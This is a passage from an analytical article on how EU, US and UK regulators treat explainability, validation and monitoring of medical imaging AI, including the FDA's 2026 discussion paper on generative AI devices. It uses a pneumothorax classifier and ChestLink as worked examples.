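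These rights may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection law, as part of a separate package of reforms (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

### A scan that a doctor signs

A radiologist signs the report after the pneumothorax classifier produces a score, so in most hospitals the decision probably isn't solely automated. But a signature alone doesn't prove this. European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted by their EU body in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

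An earlier case, C-634/21, makes the position less certain. In December 2023 the Court held that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, the classifier's score could count as an automated decision if radiologists nearly always followed it. But neither case was about medicine, and a radiologist also has the image, whereas a bank clerk may have little besides the score.

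Doctors can agree with software often without drawing strongly on it. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study seldom rejected the clots that the software reported, but they might have reached most of the same answers alone. A better test would be to have radiologists record a diagnosis before they see the software's score, then count how often they change it. A radiologist who signs reports without opening the images has not made a meaningful decision.

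In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which can report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Such a report can end an investigation, so it very likely significantly affects the patient. If so, the hospital would have to give the patient meaningful information about the logic involved. Because scans are health data, Article 22 of the GDPR would also require the patient's explicit consent, or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

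A patient whose doctor did review the scan still has the general right to a copy of their personal data. That probably includes the 0.87 if the hospital stored it, though the patient won't learn much from it without an error rate.

### United States: principles, a draft and an exemption that excludes images

American patients have no general federal right to an explanation of a device's output. The FDA's documents on the subject, whether draft or final, are nonbinding recommendations to manufacturers. Some states have added requirements. Texas, for example, has required doctors since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

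In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask manufacturers to consider the information needs of the doctors and patients who use a device, the patients whose care it affects, and others such as hospital managers and insurers. The information should cover the device's purpose, development, performance and limits. It should also cover the device's logic, defined as information about how it reached a result, but only "when available". The agencies therefore accept that some devices will have no such information.

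The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers what a manufacturer submits to the agency for an AI-enabled device and puts on its label. The manufacturer would describe the model's inputs, outputs and design, the data it learned from, and its performance in subgroups such as age, sex and type of equipment. It would also plan how to monitor performance after sale. An FDA reviewer would learn how engineers built and tested the network, but not which features it had learned to use. A subgroup test could still reveal the classifier's poor accuracy in patients with drains, but only if someone had chosen those patients as a subgroup.

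The document was still a draft in early 2026, and the agency had listed the final version among its priorities for the fiscal year ending that September. Manufacturers tend to follow such drafts because they show what reviewers are likely to ask.

In one part of American law, a program's legal status depends on whether a doctor can examine its reasons. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support software is not a medical device at all, which frees it from FDA review. The software must meet four conditions:

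1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

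The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and became more lenient in some respects, for instance towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. It still treats image analysis software as a device, as the statute requires. The pneumothorax classifier fails the first condition, so its maker can't avoid FDA review by adding an explanation, however good. A readable model that measured the gap between the lung and the chest wall would also need review. A program that worked only from the radiologist's written findings might meet the conditions.

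This gives developers of text-based software a commercial reason to make it reviewable, but developers of imaging software have no such reason. There is a decent argument for treating them differently, since a doctor can check a recommendation against a written guideline in a minute, but nobody can check what a network did with 102,400 pixel values. The rule would fit that argument better if it distinguished imaging models that doctors can check from those they can't.

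### United Kingdom: a workshop and a standard

The MHRA has explored the question through its AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies work through problems with real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes an online explainability workshop held on 18 March 2025 with people from industry, universities, the health service and the regulator. It records what participants said and is not official policy.

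Participants agreed that different people need different explanations. They thought regulators would benefit most from global explanations and clinicians from local ones, and that most patients want a readable, non-technical account of how a decision about their health was made. Participants also heard that too much information can reduce confidence, so several people favoured screens that show a summary and let users open more detail.

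The main example was OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments by extracting facts from patients' records and matching them to guidelines. Its developers had written an explainability statement, a plain-language description of how the system reaches its suggestions. Participants wanted the MHRA to consider a standard template for such statements, because existing ones often include too little about how people will use the information. OncoFlow can also display its steps as a flowchart, which is much easier for a system like this than for an image classifier, which has no comparable steps. An explainability statement for the pneumothorax classifier could describe its training and tested performance, so it would mostly provide transparency.

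Some participants worried, as Durán and Jongsma do, that SHAP and LIME rest on models that also need explaining. Others suggested checking whether several methods agree and whether their outputs seem plausible to clinicians. Agreement between methods is some evidence that they are right, though methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer. Checking with clinicians is worse, because it tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

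The workshop report also describes BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a British and American standard for applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. BS/AAMI 34971 defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, with the weight of each factor where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should provide a justification and suitable mitigations.

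Listing the weight of each factor makes little sense when the inputs are pixels, so makers of imaging software will usually have to justify using an opaque model instead. For the pneumothorax classifier, the justification might be that the best readable model finds 50 fewer cases per 1,000 at the threshold hospitals use. The manufacturer would then have to address the risk that the opaque network relies on something irrelevant.

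ISO 14971 ranks safer design first among the ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. The manufacturer should therefore try retraining the network first. If that failed, the software could detect drains and withhold its score for those patients. The last option is a line in the manual telling doctors to be careful, and the reader studies also suggest that it should rank last.

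Such standards are voluntary, but following them is a common way to show a regulator that a device meets legal requirements. The term "justification" is also vague enough that a manufacturer could simply assert that deep learning is opaque by nature. A regulator that accepted this would gain nothing from the standard. Requiring a comparison with a readable model, as Rudin proposes, would make it much harder to comply by writing a sentence of boilerplate.

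### Whether any of them demands a mechanistic account

None of these texts requires the maker of an imaging device to describe the internal steps that cause its output. The table shows each text's strongest provision on explaining the reasons for a result.

| Text | Who receives it | The most it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospital | Enough to interpret the output; any explanation feature the system has | Law, for devices from August 2028 |
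| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Ability to interpret the output with available tools | Law, for devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Law, but misses most devices |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | Law, mainly for solely automated decisions |
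| 2024 transparency principles | Users, patients and others | The logic, when available | Voluntary |
| FDA draft of 2025 | FDA and users | How the developer built and tested the model | Recommendation |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Depends on the audience | Important factors, or justification and mitigations | Voluntary |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring a mechanistic account of a model. On a very strict reading of the Court of Justice's judgment in C-203/22, a hospital that let a neural network report scans alone would have to state the principles the network applied. Nobody can do this in full, so on that reading the hospital could not lawfully use the network this way. But the Court rejected a description of every step as too complicated to be useful, and it accepted that explaining how the result would change with different input data might be enough. A developer can find this out by altering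 the image and rerunning the model, without a mechanistic account.

The judgment does require the explanation to be true of the model. Many heat maps don't meet that standard, and manufacturers and regulators have given this requirement too little attention, perhaps because the case concerned a phone contract. Neither the Court nor the AI Act specifies a test for this. A regulator could ask for the deletion test with a random-order comparison, or for the measured effect of removing each suspected shortcut. The existing wording of Article 13 would allow either request, because it already requires a manufacturer's instructions to be correct.

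## What regulators accept in place of a full explanation

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 radiology devices that use AI, and no rule required their manufacturers to explain the mechanism behind any of them. The agency accepted other evidence, only a small part of which is public.

### The public record of one device

In 2019 the FDA cleared GE's Critical Care Suite, software that looks for a pneumothorax on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's list. The main public document for a device like this is its 510(k) summary, which the company writes and the FDA posts online. Federal rules require the summary to state the intended use, compare the device with an older one and briefly describe the tests behind the application. GE published these results from 804 images, citing its FDA file:

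- an AUC of 0.96;
- 96% of large pneumothoraxes detected, and 75% of small ones;
- 94% of images without a pneumothorax correctly passed.

The split by size is useful because the man with the chest drain may have only a little air left, which would put him in the group where this software misses one case in four.

None of these figures shows how the software performs in patients who already have a drain, whether the network relies on drains, or whether anyone received treatment sooner because of the software. The federal rules don't require a summary to say where the training images came from or how results varied by age, sex or scanner.

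GE disclosed more than many companies do. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, and the average was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 after the FDA and its partner agencies published principles for such devices in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) found that 53.3% of 691 summaries left out the size of the training set and 95.5% left out patients' demographics.

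Europe's record is no better. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documents for 14 radiology products, and the median score was 29.1% of the available points. However, *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 173 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (2025) found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of products on the European market, up from 36% in 2020.

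These scores measure what the public can read. FDA reviewers and European notified bodies also see confidential files, so a device that scores 3 out of 17 may have had a thorough review, but a hospital choosing between two products can't tell whether it did.

### What each substitute can catch

Regulators and hospitals have seven main substitutes for a full explanation, and each is suited to a different kind of failure.

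| Substitute | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside validation | Reliance on one hospital's markers or scanners | A shortcut found in most hospitals, such as drains |
| Subgroup results | A high error rate that the average hides | Errors in groups that nobody recorded |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Scores that overstate the chance of disease | Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images |
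| Limits on intended use | Use on patients the manufacturer never tested | Use by doctors who ignore the limits |
| Pre-agreed change plan | An update that makes the device worse | Faults in the original version |
| Monitoring after release | Decline as patients or scanners change | Errors that the radiologists make too |
| Model card | Purchase of a tool that doesn't suit the hospital's patients | Anything the manufacturer didn't measure |

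Calibration, the match between scores and real chances, can hold in one place and fail in another. Suppose a score of 0.87 really does mean an 87% chance of a pneumothorax in a test where 30% of patients have one, and a hospital then installs the software in an emergency department where only 3% do. A probability of 0.87 is odds of 6.69 to 1. If nothing changes except how common the disease is, the odds become

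$$6.69\times\frac{0.03/0.97}{0.30/0.70}\approx 0.48$$

which is a probability of 33%. The manufacturer can correct for this, but only if the hospital knows its own rate.

In a pre-agreed change plan, the manufacturer tells the regulator what it may change and what tests each new version must pass. It can then release updates within the plan without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

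The choice of tests matters. Suppose an update raises the pneumothorax classifier's accuracy from 95% to 97% in patients without drains, but lowers it from 60% to 52% in the 10% of patients who have them. Overall accuracy rises from 91.5% to 92.5%. A plan that sets a minimum only for overall accuracy would allow the update, but one that also sets a minimum for patients with drains would block it.

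Monitoring is needed because tests on stored images measure performance only on past cases. In 2025 the FDA said that such tests are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for US radiologists, runs a monitoring registry called Assess-AI. It collects the software's results along with anonymous patient details, facts about the examination and information from the radiologist's report (ACR, 2026). A hospital can compare its figures with those of other sites that use AI for the same task. The registry covers pneumothorax, among other conditions.

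Given the reader studies, this comparison is less reliable if the radiologist saw the software's answer before writing the report, because the report is then not an independent check. A radiologist who starts accepting more of the software's wrong answers will make the software look better in the registry. A hospital can avoid this by having someone who hasn't seen the software's answers reread a random sample of scans.

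Many hospitals do much less monitoring. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, describe monitoring after release as inconsistent and underdeveloped. They say doctors end up testing the product themselves, learning by experience where it works and where it raises too many alarms.

A model card, the simplest item in the table, is a short document in a standard format that states what a model is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and where it shouldn't be used. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance includes an example. A manufacturer can fill one in without being able to explain how the network reaches its results.

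### ChestLink and the value of a narrow task

ChestLink shows how far limits on use can go. The software is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays by itself, and it passes all others to a radiologist. The man with the drain should therefore never receive a report from ChestLink alone, because his X-ray isn't normal.

This limit makes opacity easier to accept because the only mistake that can reach a patient unchecked is calling an abnormal X-ray normal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) measured how often that happened with X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink sent 1,090 of the abnormal ones (99.1%) to a radiologist, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiology reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays.

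That comparison makes the software look better than it is. The software was set so cautiously that it also passed on 309 of the 429 normal X-rays for human review. A radiologist who called nearly everything abnormal would also miss very little. The software could have reported only 120 normal X-rays by itself, or 7.8% of all the X-rays.

The tool would also have reported as normal the ten abnormal X-rays it missed, so 10 of its 130 reports (7.7%) would have been wrong. That share is high partly because 72% of these patients had abnormal X-rays. In a clinic where 10% do, the same error rates would make about one report in 280 wrong.

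Raz and colleagues see a drawback to the restriction. They argue that if ChestLink had learned from every kind of case under doctors' supervision, the evidence could have shown whether the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. They are right that nobody knows this, but it is a weaker argument for removing the restriction, because supervised use could provide the same evidence while the restriction stays in place.

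### What a test without a single miss can prove

ChestLink missed one of 617 critical cases. Even if another product missed none in its test, its true miss rate could be well above zero, because the test might by chance have included only cases the product could catch.

If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ diseased patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

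$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Diseased patients tested, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only patients who have the disease count towards $n$. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a company needs about 300,000 ordinary X-rays to find 3,000 cases, unless it deliberately selects X-rays that show one. Real tests have been much smaller. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 authorised devices. Among those that disclosed the size of their test, the median was 300 patients or images, including those without the disease.

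A large test can also include very few patients of a particular type. Suppose a company tests its model on 3,000 patients with a pneumothorax, 30 of whom have an unusual type of drain, and the model misses none. The company can claim a miss rate below 0.1% overall, but only below 10% for those 30. If the true miss rate for patients with that drain were 5%, there would still be a 21% chance of no misses among the 30 ($0.95^{30}$).

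Testing more patients would solve this if the company knew which group to enlarge. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% in each of ten groups would take 30,000 cases. The company can't do this for every combination of age, scanner, implant and illness, so an explanation could be more useful than another thousand random cases. If heat maps or edited images suggested that the network responds to a certain type of drain, the company could test the network on 300 patients who have one.

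The rule also holds only if future patients resemble those in the test. A perfect result in 3,000 patients in Boston does not set an upper limit on the miss rate in Nairobi, or in Boston after the hospital replaces its scanners.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

These substitutes work best for software with a narrow task and a fixed set of possible answers, which systems that write reports or answer questions don't have. On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper about such systems with 26 questions for the public. The paper stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes.

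Two recent studies concluded that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules to evaluate effectively, according to an FDA paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA paper also acknowledges that manufacturers may not be able to test a representative sample of such a device's possible inputs and outputs. A report that marks just 14 findings as present or absent has $2^{14}$, or 16,384, possible versions, before adding size or location.

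The first proposal is to judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several of the agency's examples.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
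|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice doesn't lower its level. The paper counts both sending everybody to the emergency department and sending too few people as harm.

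The proposal comes closest to rewarding an explanation in how it treats software that only supplies a measurement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that such software may still carry significant risk if its users can't independently judge whether the measurement is right. By that reasoning, a tool that draws the lung's edge and reports a gap of 12 millimetres should rank as less risky than one that reports only the number, because a radiologist can check the drawing against the image.

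### Assessing software as if it were a doctor

The paper's main idea is a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Medical students take standard exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but nobody tests them on every patient they could meet.

For software, benchmarking would take the place of exams. Manufacturers would run standard tests on the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and screens, and not just on the foundation model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

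- Safety covers recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, and admitting uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication.
- Generalisability covers consistent answers when inputs vary, and performance across groups of patients.
- The last element applies only to software agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It covers planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

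None of the ten, as Innolitics describes them, asks how the model reaches its answers.

Clinical confirmation would then test the product in more realistic conditions. The options range from stored patient data to a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. In between are trained actors who play patients, clinicians who judge the product's answers in real cases, and "shadow deployment". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes shadow deployment as running the device in a live hospital without affecting anyone's care. The FDA suggests that a prospective study may not always be necessary and asks how large the other tests should be, a problem the rule of three illustrates.

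In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory specialist, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the checks that device manufacturers already carry out. She also points out that the paper she is criticizing doesn't explain how a manufacturer should decide what its product must achieve, and that without this nobody can say what counts as a pass.

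A deeper problem with the comparison to doctors is that an exam is informative about a doctor because related human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can find a pneumothorax on 50 exam X-rays can almost certainly find one on an X-ray with inverted colours, and won't report one on an X-ray with the lungs erased, so examiners don't need to test for either and don't.

An exam score can be much weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor with a similar score. The commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested recognised most lesions, but they often still reported a finding after software had erased the lesion.

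Innolitics says the FDA's paper also names contamination as a problem with public benchmarks, meaning that a model's training data may include the test questions. The model may then have memorised them, as a student might memorise past papers, but it can do so on a much larger scale.

Doctors are less predictable than this contrast suggests. Even very experienced radiologists often misread mammograms when an AI's suggestion was wrong, and licensing exams had not revealed this weakness. A manufacturer can also examine software in ways that no medical board can examine a doctor. It can run the software on 100,000 cases overnight, repeat one case with the drain painted out, and know that every copy of the same version with the same settings will behave the same way.

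The analogy is therefore a reasonable guide to the stages of assessment but a poor one for choosing the questions. The consistency tests that Innolitics lists include repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations. An imaging product also needs tests on edited images, such as those with lesions erased, markers swapped or drains removed. These tests would look strange in a medical exam, but they are the most likely to reveal a model that passes for the wrong reasons.

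### Files on foundation models

A company that builds a report-writing product on another company's foundation model may know little about that model. The FDA's paper suggests that the model's developer could send the agency a confidential file, which the product's manufacturer could cite with permission. According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups and a commitment to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that this would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

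Such files would give more information to regulators, but not to hospitals or patients. They also depend on developers choosing to take part, and the paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The promise to announce updates may be the most valuable item. Without it, a developer could change the model behind a hospital's report-writing software without telling the software's manufacturer, whose test results would then no longer apply to the product in use.

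### More uncertainty before release

The most contentious idea, which the FDA is considering, is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely once it is on the market. The FDA describes three ways to monitor it: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for signs that performance is getting worse.

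Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the trade and proposed something like it to an FDA committee in 2024. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change. It also argues that such a study can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the trade, but its point about changing models is right.

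Relying on monitoring after release exposes the first patients to errors that a larger test could have found beforehand. Suppose a product goes on sale after a test on 300 diseased patients with no misses. Its true miss rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if hospitals use the product on 10,000 diseased patients a month, it will miss about 100 of them in the first month. Independent clinicians who reviewed a random 5% of the 10,000 cases would find about five misses, enough to raise the alarm. A test on 3,000 diseased patients before release would have found about 30, with no patient relying on the result. Radiologists would catch some of the 100 missed cases, but the reader studies give little reason to expect them to catch nearly all.

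Accepting monitoring in place of a full explanation looks better for software that a radiologist always checks than for software that reports alone. It also requires a regulator who can act quickly on bad results. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. She notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later evidence to fill some gaps, but says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it.

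Makers of ordinary imaging software have asked the FDA for a similar arrangement. ACR describes a petition under which a company with at least one cleared product for detecting, diagnosing or prioritising disease could launch similar ones without a 510(k) application, within certain limits, in return for monitoring. The pneumothorax classifier is this kind of product. If the FDA agreed, the public might lose even the short summary that such applications now produce, unless the agency required something in its place.

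### What the public comments dispute

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, a news article from a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters.

One dispute is over who should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026) writes in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to take responsibility, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The reader studies partly support this position, since doctors do not reliably catch a model's errors. But a manufacturer can't know that a hospital has changed its scanner settings unless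 the hospital tells it, so at least some of the monitoring has to happen locally.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk on two scales but says the FDA's paper gives no consistent way to place a device on either. Two companies could describe nearly identical products in slightly different words and face very different regulation as a result. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also doesn't want the FDA to assume that software for patients is riskier than software for doctors.

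The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a product will perform. Its members include companies whose products would have to take the tests, but its reasoning is sound. Unlike a specific result such as "missed 4 of 400 small pneumothoraxes in patients with drains", a certificate of general competence would encourage hospitals to assume that a model good at one task is also good at related ones, as a doctor usually is.

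Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question this approach and doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the US, state boards license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so neither might clearly have authority over software that is assessed for competency like a doctor but sold as a device.

Opinion had already split in a similar way. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in general, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted no new requirements, MedTech Dive reports. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association argued at the time that gaps remained in how the agency monitors such devices. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque,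 2025) reports that in early 2025 the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the ACR wanted the agency to update its procedures.

### Software that drafts reports

The FDA has given breakthrough designation to some software that drafts radiology reports. A device can qualify if it might diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. The FDA grants the designation before deciding whether the device is safe and effective, and the company then gets more contact with FDA staff and faster review. By late 2024, the FDA had designated more than 1,000 devices of all kinds as breakthroughs and authorised about 130 of them, though others were still in development.

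Sources disagree on whether any generative product has been through the whole process. MedTech Dive says no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, and Mesko found none on the FDA's list in September. Innolitics says the agency cleared UpDoc, a non-imaging product that uses a language model, in December 2025. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

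Shadow deployment suits report-drafting software well. For a month, the software could draft a report on every chest X-ray without showing it to anyone, and independent radiologists could then compare a sample of the drafts with the images. This would measure how often a draft omits a pneumothorax or reports one that is not there.

Testing the software alone would not show what happens when a tired radiologist starts from a fluent draft that says "no pneumothorax". According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA recognises that for some uses the person and the software should be assessed together. That seems clearly right for drafted reports. The test would have to include planted errors, so that researchers could count how many reach the signed report.

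### Accrediting the hospital

Some failures depend on where the software runs. In December 2026 the ACR launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, the first of its kind according to *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. Assessors will look at security and privacy, staff training, who is in charge of the software, how it connects to other systems, and how the facility tests it before use and monitors it afterwards. The programme also covers some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device.

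It grew out of a practice standard that the ACR approved earlier in the year and a simpler recognition scheme, ARCH-AI. AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities* lists a multidisciplinary governance group and an inventory of the hospital's algorithms among ARCH-AI's criteria. A hospital needs the inventory so that, when it learns of a fault in one version of a classifier, it can check whether it is running that version.

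Testing before use comes closest to replacing an explanation. A hospital might run the pneumothorax classifier on X-rays of 30 of its own patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain. A perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate of 10%, so the test isn't enough to certify the product, but it is very good at exposing a serious fault. If the classifier detected only 60% of such cases, the chance of getting all 30 right would be less than one in a million, and the hospital would probably see about 12 misses. It could then avoid using the software on patients with drains, even without knowing why it fails on them.
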